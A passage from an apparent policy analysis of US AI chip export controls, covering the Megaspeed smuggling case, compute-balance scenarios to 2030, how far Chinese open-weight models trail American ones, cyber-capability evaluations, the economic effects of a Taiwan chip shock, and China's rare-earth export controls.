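The case of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company whose missing chips account for much of the alleged smuggling, shows how long the US government can take to act on a suspicion. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), US authorities opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its internal list of customers it would not supply, and American and Singaporean officials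 inspected a site. BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection.

The public still doesn't know for certain why the listing took so long. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, then delayed the listing for months while Bessent and others pressed for it. If the reports are accurate, Nvidia affected Washington's decision about one of its own large customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) puts the reported value of the deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed at $12 billion.

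Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it has complied with all applicable laws, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). BIS listed it, together with related companies and a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, for a "significant risk" of diversion, which is a lower standard than proof that chips reached China. Liang (2026) reports in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* that the investigations in the United States and Singapore are still open.

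### Rhodium's scenarios to 2030

Rhodium Group estimated how different policies would change the balance of compute. It compared all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. Its ratios are therefore much lower than IFP's, which ranged from 21 to 49 but covered only new chips and assumed a complete cut-off.

In the first scenario, Trump makes a deal with China, and Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. The American advantage peaks at 7 times in 2027 and then declines. In the second, Washington enforces its rules on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The advantage in 2027 is then 12 times instead of 6. By 2030 the result depends heavily on how fast China expands its own chip production:

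| US policy | American advantage in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deal with China | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese production grows at the same rate under both policies, strict enforcement always leaves the United States further ahead. But supporters of sales say that enforcement makes Chinese production grow faster. If they are right, a deal with slow growth should be compared to enforcement with fast growth, and the US advantage is fivefold in both cases. Strict enforcement could therefore have a large effect by 2030 or almost none, depending on the replacement rate.

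There is also disagreement about which year matters most, which Rhodium connect to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the first country to achieve it could gain a decisive lead within months. In that case, the advantage in 2027 matters most and strict enforcement looks much better. Huang and others expect AI to develop more gradually, which makes 2030 and later more important. Rhodium consider a muddled course between the two scenarios most likely.

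### Reactions since the rule

China's Commerce Ministry said on 17 November that it firmly opposed the rule and that the measures interfered with normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies. It also warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

American officials and politicians have talked mainly of tightening the controls. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said on 29 November that Washington would do so if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, expected support from both parties for a new law. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of putting profits ahead of national security and asked why the government had let him do it (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript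 of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### Finding out how much Chinese companies rent

The new rule will give BIS incomplete data on rented compute. BIS will receive licence applications from data centres above the threshold and monthly reports on American companies' chips in the five countries. It may not learn about smaller rentals, recommendation systems or chips in the United States. BIS could still publish the total TPP in the applications each quarter, by country, without naming any customer.

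Company accounts are another possible source. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) mentions prepayments of billions of dollars for rented AI computing. A researcher who knew the length of such a contract and the hourly price could estimate the number of chips:

chips rented = contract value ÷ (price per chip per hour × hours in the contract)

For example, a three-year, $1 billion contract at $2 per chip per hour would rent about 19,000 chips. The $2 rate is illustrative, and large customers often get confidential discounts. Even so, twenty such contracts would give a better estimate of the market's size than multiplying a few known projects by a guess.

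Researchers could estimate the replacement rate by using the unequal supply of H200s. Several Chinese internet companies received about 10,000 each in 2026, while others received few or none. If the companies that received H200s then ordered fewer Huawei chips than similar companies did, the difference would give an estimate of the rate. The Chinese government may have chosen the recipients for reasons that also affected their orders, such as how much they had already bought from Huawei, so researchers would need data on orders from before 2026. They would also need Huawei's supply figures for each customer, because sales data don't distinguish a company that can't get Huawei chips from one that doesn't want them.

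### Finding out how governments decide and who persuades them

Very little research explains how officials in Washington or Beijing reach these decisions. In Washington, a policy change can come from the president, BIS, the Treasury or the National Security Council, and the published rules rarely show which estimates officials used. BIS made no public forecast for the H200, so researchers can't tell whether BIS was wrong about that chip. Congress could require BIS to publish, with each major chip rule, a forecast of China's compute, Huawei's sales and American revenue. Researchers could then compare the forecast with what happened.

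Beijing's decisions are even harder to study. Much of what outsiders know about the H200 restrictions comes from anonymous sources quoted by journalists. Researchers do not know which agency decides how many chips a company may import, or whether companies have to buy domestic chips in return. Interviews with procurement managers might help, but managers in China take a risk by discussing these matters.

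It is hard to measure how much influence companies have. Huang lobbied for months before Trump approved the H200, but Trump may also have wanted a deal with Xi or revenue from the tariff, and might have approved the sales anyway. The public comments on the November rule provide a better test. Companies, foreign governments and think tanks can ask BIS to raise the threshold, remove a country or widen an exemption, and BIS publishes their comments unless they mark them as confidential. When the final rule comes out, researchers can record which requests BIS granted and whether it granted those from large companies more often than similar requests from others.

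BIS narrowed its 2007 rule on goods with military uses after receiving public comments. But public comments would not include private lobbying, such as a phone call from a company's lawyer or a meeting with the president, so researchers would also need officials' calendars and correspondence. They can request these under freedom of information law, though the records can take years to arrive.

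## Whether less computing power means weaker Chinese AI

The US government restricts chip sales because it expects that with fewer chips China will build weaker AI models, and so have less military and economic power. China's recent models suggest that model quality depends only loosely on the number of chips. ChinaTalk estimates that China can use about 14% of the world's AI compute, including chips it rents abroad, yet the best Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months on many tests.

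Many of these Chinese models are open-weight. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the model. The best American models are closed, so customers can use them only through a service the developer controls.

### How far Chinese models trail

In early December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured its lag on the Progress Index, a scale that the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to compare models from different years:

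lag = today's date − date when a public closed model first reached the same score

On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337, and the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. An earlier Anthropic model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before. This lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and 52 days when the company began selling access to the model on 23 October.

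The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon and four other American companies together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so having a lot of chips doesn't guarantee a good model.

Other tests put Chinese models further behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results had put the model level with American models that were two months old, but CAISI (2026) found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. On a well-known set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test that asks models to rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

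CAISI combined its test results using a statistical method from school examinations. The method gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so the 460-point gap multiplies them by about 14. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time, so a lag of eight months can matter a great deal to a user.

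Several other estimates exist. Epoch AI combines many tests into its own index. CAISI (2026) also assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute tested only hacking skills, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Source | Models that lag | Period | Lag behind the leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 3 months |
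| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | First half of 2026 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |

The choice of benchmark explains part of the spread in estimates. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 8 to 10 months on private ones but only 4 to 6 on public ones. Developers may be training their models for the public benchmarks, or the private ones may be harder.

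The estimated lag also depends on how months are counted, because companies release models in jumps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines to both countries' models, as CAISI does. Raschka's rule tends to give a shorter lag, because the first American model to pass a given score usually exceeds it by some margin.

A lag in months is also a poor guide to the difference in scores. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7%. On the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis uses to compare new releases, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 at its launch, three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later the gap was 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached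 a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026), presumably because newer American models had come out.

These comparisons cover only models that the public can use. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do, the real gap is larger than the comparisons show.

### Whether US controls pushed China towards open models

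*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) argues that the US controls may have made open models more attractive to China. A Chinese company that could lose access to foreign chips or AI services has good reason to want a model it can shrink, modify and run on whatever hardware it has. Outsiders can also improve an open model. Jin and colleagues studied 1,981 American and Chinese models and found that the best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals, especially among small models.

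Jin and colleagues combined Chinese policy documents, a list of model releases, scientific papers, the company affiliations of the papers' authors, US patents and activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Their main test uses GitHub forks, the copies programmers usually make when they want to build on someone else's project. They counted weekly forks before and after four US policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

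Around these events, forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week in China and by 0.012 in the United States. The difference is one extra fork per project every seven or eight weeks. Jin and colleagues also compared these projects with others unrelated to language models, to allow for general changes in how much Chinese and American programmers use GitHub.

The weakest part of this test is how it identifies a programmer's country. Jin and colleagues had only the hour of each fork, and they counted forks up to hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub records times in Coordinated Universal Time, so the "Chinese" group probably includes forks made during most of the working day in India and Europe and the morning in New York. The test is therefore closer to comparing two halves of the world than two countries.

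Other events could also have caused the increase. For example, programmers might have copied more projects because DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, the same month as the last of the four policy events.

Jin and colleagues also found that China published more papers on efficient AI after 2022, relative to the United States. But they compared numbers of papers, and Chinese AI research overall was growing quickly. To tell whether Chinese researchers had shifted towards efficiency, one would need to know what share of their AI papers dealt with it.

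The study therefore shows that China's open models spread as the US controls tightened, but not that the controls caused the spread. Jin and colleagues mostly use cautious wording such as "associated with", and they note that Chinese policy already encouraged open collaboration in 2015. Even if the controls were the cause, the study is about how Chinese developers share their models, and it doesn't test whether a shortage of chips made those models weaker.

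### Why the gap in models could be smaller than the gap in chips

Chinese developers prefer to credit efficient training for their models' performance. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia had limited to satisfy earlier US rules. According to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), Moonshot attributes the improvement in Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, to its own designs. One of these designs saves computation by activating only part of the model for each piece of text.

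But efficiency alone can't explain why the gap between Chinese and American models is small. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish much of their methodology, so American companies can use the same methods on many more chips. For the gap to stay small, extra compute must bring diminishing returns, or American companies must be using their compute less well. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Nathan Lambert calls it "surprising" that closed models did not pull further ahead, given the difference in compute.

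Chinese developers may also learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic has repeatedly accused Chinese companies of this. 佘 points out that Moonshot improved Kimi even after American developers had strengthened their defences, which suggests that Chinese progress doesn't depend entirely on distillation. Distillation may still have played a part, since Moonshot could have used answers collected earlier or found ways round the defences. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so Moonshot did not have to build a new model from scratch.

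At its release, Kimi K3 was about three months behind the best American models on the Progress Index, but far behind them in hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, may explain the difference. The public versions of the best American models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so a Chinese developer can collect few good answers on that subject. Researchers could test this explanation by checking, across many subjects, whether Chinese models lag most where American models refuse to answer.

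A third explanation is that Chinese developers have more good chips than the controls might suggest. Epoch AI looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. About a million Nvidia GPUs reached China legally in 2024 alone, most of them slower versions made for China. Smuggled and rented chips add to that supply.

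A country's best model also depends less on its total compute than on how much one company can put into a single training run. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, equivalent to running 2,000 chips for about two months. China has hundreds of times as many chips. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the experiments before the final run, but it shows that one company can train a strong model despite a national shortage.

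### Why training, experiments and deployment respond differently

A developer with too few chips can often make up for it by training for longer:

training time = computation needed ÷ (number of chips × useful speed per chip)

If a model takes 50 million H100-hours to train, a company with 100,000 H100s can train it in three weeks, while a company with 10,000 needs seven months. The smaller company gets the same model six months later. A shortage of chips could therefore produce the kind of lag that the tests show, although the lag could have other causes. The smaller company could instead train a smaller model and accept somewhat worse results.

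Training requires many chips to work together without frequent faults, and Huawei's software is less reliable than Nvidia's. Epoch AI reports that ByteDance and Tencent have therefore said they plan to keep their Nvidia chips for training and use Huawei's to run finished models. In its view, scarcity makes it much more expensive, but not impossible, for Chinese developers to build frontier models.

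AI developers have to test many ideas to find the few that work, and a developer with a tenth of the chips can run roughly a tenth as many experiments of the same size. A follower needs fewer failed experiments, because it can see which products succeeded and read what others published. If this is right, a shortage of compute makes it harder for China to overtake the United States than to stay a few months behind. Nobody outside the companies seems to have the data to check this, because developers rarely disclose how much compute they use for experiments.

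Deployment is the hardest use of computing power to delay. A company needs more chips as it gains users, and AI agents need far more than chatbots because they work on a task for hours. In AISI's tests, a single attempt at a simulated cyberattack could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. If a company has half the chips it needs, it can make its model use less computing power, limit how much customers use it, or turn some customers away.

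Benchmarks measure whether a model can solve a task, not how many customers can use it at the same time. Prices are little better as evidence of that capacity. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The low price suggests that DeepSeek's model is cheap to run, but not that DeepSeek has enough chips to meet demand at that price. 佘 notes that Chinese companies released only smaller, cheaper "Flash" models between late July and the launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Either a chip shortage or a decision to compete on price would explain this.

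Publishing a model's weights shifts some of this burden to whoever runs the model. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia H200s and B200s, and any foreign company can do the same. A Chinese model can then spread around the world without running on chips in China, though the company that runs it may keep most of the income.

Cheaper models don't necessarily reduce the need for chips. *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?* (Liu, 2026) reports that after Moonshot released Kimi K3, analysts still expected demand for compute to rise.

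The next two years should provide a better test of how much compute matters. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. If Chinese models stay a few months behind while the compute gap grows, the link between compute and model quality must be weak, at least for developers that are catching up with the leaders. The remote access rule allows a more precise comparison. After the licensing deadline in February 2027, researchers could check whether Chinese developers that had rented many chips abroad fall further behind than those that had rented few. They would need to know how much each developer had rented, which is not public.

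### From better models to national power

The best evidence on security comes from hacking tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which Kimi K3 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the two best American models.

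The institutes also asked Kimi K3 to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The most serious result was running the model's own code on the target, which Kimi K3 never did and the leading models did for 20 flaws on average. These results may not hold for K3.1 Pro.

The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test can't show how a model would perform against a well-protected target. It also doesn't measure Chinese power specifically, because Moonshot published the weights, and criminals and other governments can use Kimi K3 as easily as the Chinese army can. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar skills become freely available.

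No published study seems to measure how much a better AI model strengthens an armed force, or how much falling several months behind weakens it. Armed forces keep their results secret, and many military systems probably don't need the newest language model. For instance, a drone can recognise vehicles using a small model that runs on board.

A shortage of chips might also affect the military last. ChinaTalk estimates that surveillance, military and similar uses take less than a fifth of the computing power China uses to run models. If Beijing supplies its armed forces first, private companies would bear most of the shortage.

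Without secret data, researchers could still give teams of officers the same planning, logistics or intelligence problems, let each team use a model from a different date, and compare the results. That would show whether six months of progress makes a noticeable difference to military work, though not whether it would change the outcome of a war.

The economic link is a little easier to study, but here too there seems to be no estimate of what the controls cost China's economy through weaker models. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, a much bigger gap than the one in test scores. Lower prices, fewer paying customers and a shortage of chips could all contribute, but the revenue figures don't show how much each does. Lambert thinks the long-term race depends more on economics than on ability, and that closed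 models tend to be more useful than open ones with similar scores.

Revenue also doesn't measure the value users get from free models. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese models appear in papers by researchers at American companies but rarely in US patents. They think companies avoid naming Chinese models in patents out of legal and political caution. The delay before patent applications become public could also explain part of the difference.

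A rough calculation shows what an economic study would have to find out. If AI makes an economy grow by an extra amount each year, a country that always uses older models loses roughly:

loss of output = extra growth per year × lag in years

If AI adds an extra 1.5% a year to output, a seven-month lag means a loss of about 0.9% of output. But this assumes that companies adopt each new model at once. If Chinese factories and offices take five years to adopt AI, the slow adoption matters much more than a seven-month lag in the models, which would be in line with Ding and Dafoe's argument about general-purpose technologies. Researchers could ask Chinese companies which AI tasks they had postponed, and whether the reason was model quality, price or a lack of computing capacity.

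## What a supply shock from Taiwan or China would do

US export controls have reduced China's supply of AI chips gradually, but a blockade or war around Taiwan could stop most of the world's supply of advanced chips within days. China could also cause a shortage by withholding materials that chipmakers and their customers need. It refines most of the world's rare earths and has restricted exports of several other such materials.

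Economists have to model the loss of Taiwan's chip supply because it has never happened, but they can study the 2010 shock to the supply of Chinese minerals.

### How a chip shortage spreads through an economy

Most models begin with an input-output table, which records what each industry buys from the others. This one describes an invented country, in billions of dollars a year:

| What the industry pays for | Car makers | Steel mills |
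|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 | 0 |
| Steel | 20 | 0 |
| Other inputs | 48 | 30 |
| Wages and profits | 30 | 20 |
| Total sales | 100 | 50 |

Suppose the country loses 30% of its chips, worth $0.6 billion. If no car works without its chips, the car makers build 30% fewer cars, and their wages and profits fall by $9 billion. They also buy $6 billion less steel. Wages and profits are 40% of the steel mills' sales, so the mills lose another $2.4 billion:

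loss = (30% × $30 billion) + (30% × $20 billion × 40%) = $11.4 billion

The loss is 19 times the value of the missing chips. A full table would continue the calculation to the mills' own suppliers.

This result depends on how quickly buyers can switch suppliers. If the car makers replace half the missing chips, the loss falls to $5.7 billion. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) models shocks with no adjustment, which is a reasonable assumption for the first weeks, but over several years companies can redesign products and build new factories. The Council on Foreign Relations expects that replacing Taiwan's lost chip capacity would take years.

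### Why China is more exposed than the United States

In October 2026 Epoch AI used input-output tables to model a shock to Taiwan and a decoupling of supply chains. It estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. This is probably because factories make up more of China's economy. A phone factory has to stop when it runs out of chips, while an American software company can keep working on the computers it already owns.

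Bloomberg Economics (2026) modelled several possible futures for Taiwan and estimated how much each would change economic output (GDP) in the first year:

| Scenario | World | China | United States | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher tensions | −0.2% | −0.6% | −0.2% | – |
| Blockade | −5.3% | −8.9% | −3.2% | −12.5% |
| War between the US and China | −9.6% | −11% | −6.6% | −40% |

In Bloomberg's blockade scenario, China's loss is 2.8 times the American loss, close to Epoch AI's ratio. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because both studies rely on input-output tables and Bloomberg's scenario also includes new tariffs. In its war scenario, where the United States and China stop trading altogether, the ratio falls to 1.7.

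### What drives Bloomberg's numbers

By Bloomberg's count, Taiwan had 62% of the world's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips in 2024 and 31% for less advanced ones. In the blockade scenario, output of smartphones and other advanced electronics falls by 60%, and output of cars and home electronics by 30%. These cuts nearly match the lost chip supply because Bloomberg treats chips as a "golden screw", a part without which production stops.

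In the war scenario, China also halts its own chip exports, which removes another 32% of the world's capacity for older types of chip, and fighting disrupts ports across East Asia. Outside China, output falls by 75% in advanced electronics and 65% in the other industries that use chips. China keeps its own older chips, so its manufacturers face a shortfall of only 30%. Bloomberg assumed the 40% loss for Taiwan based on other modern wars, rather than calculating it from the effects on chips or trade.

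Industries that use chips as direct inputs produce 5.3% of the world's output. If the blockade cut that output by 30% to 60%, the direct loss from missing chips would be roughly 1.6% to 3.2% of world GDP. The rest of the blockade's cost comes from tariffs, falling financial markets and effects on other industries.

Two assumptions may make the estimates too high. Bloomberg assumes both crises last a year, although it thinks a war might last a few months and a blockade would probably end much sooner. It also makes little allowance for stockpiles. The estimates may be too low in other ways, because the war scenario leaves out a Chinese ban on mineral and magnet exports, and the model may understate how far American share prices would fall if AI companies could not get chips. Bloomberg estimates that a war would cost more than 15% of world GDP if every industry that uses chips stopped completely.

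### How far other estimates disagree

The Institute for Economics and Peace estimates that a blockade would cost the world $2.7 trillion, or 2.8% of world GDP, about half of Bloomberg's percentage. But its estimate of Taiwan's loss, published by Vision of Humanity, is nearly 40%, about three times Bloomberg's. The two organisations therefore disagree about how the losses would be distributed as well as about the total.

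In 2022, the American chip industry's trade association commissioned a confidential report on the effects of losing Taiwan's chips. According to Ground News' *Secret Report Warned Taiwan Chip Loss Would Rival Great Depression*, it projected that the loss would reduce output by 11% in the United States and 16% in China. The American figure is more than three times Bloomberg's for a blockade. Outsiders can't check the report's model, and the association's members were seeking subsidies for American factories at the time.

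The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, more recently put the possible American loss at $1.6 trillion, according to SETN's *美國AI命脈握在台灣 智庫呼籲白宮勿用關稅找麻煩* (2026). That is about 5% of annual US output.

A 2023 working paper from the US International Trade Commission, cited by ITIF (2025), estimated that a major disruption in Taiwan would raise US logic chip prices by 59%. Buyers who pay the higher price still get chips, whereas in Bloomberg's model many factories get none. Both could happen, at different stages of a disruption or to different buyers.

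### What would happen to AI computing power

China's economy may be more exposed to a general chip shortage, but the American AI industry depends more on Taiwan than the Chinese one does, because Huawei now relies on SMIC in mainland China rather than on TSMC. Bloomberg's figure of 62% for cutting-edge chips understates the danger for AI, since Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

AI companies would keep the chips they had, but in ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, Eric Breckenfeld, a chip industry policy specialist, expects that Google and Amazon would stop building servers and cloud computing would basically stop growing.

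China's share of the world's AI compute would grow slowly. The DIGITIMES forecast implies that China will make about 1.6 million H100e of AI chips in 2026, while the world's stock could reach about 52 million by the end of the year. If China kept up that rate while all other production stopped, its share would rise by only two or three percentage points a year. Even that estimate may be too high, because Huawei needs foreign memory and a war would disrupt Chinese factories too. No published estimate seems to separate a shock's effect on AI compute from its effect on the whole economy.

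### Whether Taiwan's chips deter an attack

Some people in Taiwan and the United States believe that the world's need for Taiwanese chips protects the island, an idea they call the silicon shield. In one version, Beijing would not attack because China needs the chips. In another, Washington would have to defend Taiwan because the United States needs them.

The cost estimates support the argument about Beijing. An earlier Bloomberg Economics study estimated that a war would cost about $10 trillion and concluded that all sides had a strong incentive to avoid one. Invading would probably not give China a working chip industry, because missiles could damage the fabs, engineers might refuse to work, and Washington could extend its export controls to the island. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* recommends that American officials use this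 dependence to argue for stability, including in talks with Beijing.

RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* concludes that the United States would have few good responses if China moved to take over Taiwan, because helping the Taiwanese resist could prolong the chip shortage until American voters would no longer tolerate it. Dependence on Taiwanese chips might deter the United States from defending the island more than it deters China from attacking. RAND based this on a tabletop exercise with officials from Congress and the executive branch. Such an exercise can reveal options that planners have overlooked, but the participants did not face real voters or shortages.

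Chinese leaders may also care more about other things than about chips. Bloomberg thinks an invasion is most likely if Beijing believes Taiwan is about to separate permanently, since the Communist Party has tied its legitimacy to unification. Japan's response to the American oil embargo of 1941 shows that a government can start a war despite enormous economic risks.

American policy may be weakening both versions of the shield. The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40% of US demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Taiwan has called a shift on that scale impossible. Campanella and Haigh cite an industry forecast that the United States will have almost 30% of the world's capacity for chips below ten nanometres by 2032. A country that makes more of its own chips has less reason to fight for Taiwan's.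 Export controls could also give China less reason to avoid a war, because it loses less from the destruction of factories that can't sell it their best chips.

### Evidence that could test the silicon shield

The total cost of a war exaggerates what chips contribute to deterrence. China would lose its trade with the United States in Bloomberg's war scenario even if Taiwan made no chips at all. The relevant number is:

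chip deterrent = China's loss in a war − China's loss in the same war if chip supplies continued

Bloomberg could calculate this by running its model twice and comparing the results. Even a large difference would show only that China has a reason to hold back, so researchers would also need evidence of what influences its leaders. They could search Chinese military writing and officials' speeches for discussions of TSMC in arguments about the timing of an attack, though published texts may omit the most sensitive debates.

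Tabletop exercises could provide better evidence if organisers ran many of them. Half the American teams could play with today's dependence on Taiwan, and the other half with 40% of advanced chips made in the United States. If the second group defended Taiwan less often, that would support the idea that dependence commits Washington to the island, while a result in the other direction would support RAND's concern. Testing Beijing's decisions the same way, with China specialists playing its leaders, would be less convincing because nobody knows how well they imitate the real leadership.

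### China's controls on minerals

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals that manufacturers use in products such as magnets, lighting and electronics. China mines about 60% of the world's rare earths and processes about 90%. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use gallium and germanium, which are not rare earths.

| Announced | What China restricted | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
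| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including two used in high-performance magnets; each export needs a licence | In force |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, some processing technology, and foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Like America's foreign direct product rule, China's October 2025 rules covered goods made abroad. Beijing suspended them for a year as part of a deal between Xi and Trump, and on 9 November 2026 extended the suspension by two months (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The suspension also covers controls on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology (Business Standard, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10*, 2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) warns that a two-month extension does not settle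 the dispute, especially since the April 2025 licensing requirements remain in force.

Beijing extended its suspension of export controls on gallium and germanium on 24 November, a week after it had threatened countermeasures against the American remote access rule. A Chinese trade researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called this a sign of goodwill. The suspension never covered China's ban on sales of dual-use goods to the US military, which dates from the same 2024 notice as the suspended controls.

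It is hard to say how badly a full ban would hurt American chipmakers. They buy about $27 billion of equipment and materials a year, and 95% comes from companies based in the United States, Europe and Japan. But *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026) cites an industry study which found that only 68% of the inputs are made in those regions. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) puts the share that originates in China at just over 5%, which would be about $1.4 billion. The amount is small, but the lack of a single cheap material can still stop production.

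Cheap materials can also give a country great power over another. *Supply Chain Disruptions* measures this power as the damage to the target divided by the damage to the disrupter's industries. If China gave up $1 billion of mineral sales and American industry lost $20 billion of output, the ratio would be 20. A ban on expensive AI chips could do more total damage but have a lower ratio, because the seller would give up so much revenue.

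### What happened after the rare-earth limits of 2010

China tightened its limits on rare-earth exports in 2010 after a territorial dispute with Japan. World prices rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level and stayed high for about five years. China relaxed the limits in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) studied how this affected the industries that use rare earths. Ordinary input-output tables don't list rare earths separately, so the team built one that does, using official data on the quantity of each element in each product and industry data on prices. They then compared industries that relied heavily on hard-to-replace elements with industries that did not, before and after 2010. To measure innovation, they used a language model to find patents that described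 better ways of using rare earths or doing without them.

Outside China, these patents increased sharply, and by more than patents overall. Exports grew too. Compared with the years before 2010, an industry one standard deviation more sensitive to rare earths than average gained 0.35 percentage points of extra export growth a year up to 2018, or about 2.8% over eight years. The effect was largest in Europe and Japan. Rare-earth-intensive industries in China, which still had plenty of rare earths, had no similar export growth.

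The export result compares industries within the same country, so it does not by itself show that Japan or Europe gained from China's limits. Alfaro and colleagues estimated the overall effect with a model of world trade, in which China gains a lot and other countries lose considerably if technology is fixed. When companies can invent ways to use less rare earth material, other countries avoid almost all of the loss and China gains modestly.

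Buyers also found other ways round the limits. According to the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free trade, the quotas were regularly evaded, new mines opened in the United States and Australia, and China's share of the rare-earth market fell from over 90% to about 70% by 2014.

Still, China could use rare earths as a threat again in 2025, so 15 years of adaptation had not removed the chokepoint. Thakare and Verma's *How China's Rare Earth Export Restrictions Triggered Diversification* describes another round of diversification since then. Prices fell once China relaxed its earlier limits, which probably made it harder for new mines and refineries elsewhere to survive.

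### What this implies for other chokepoints

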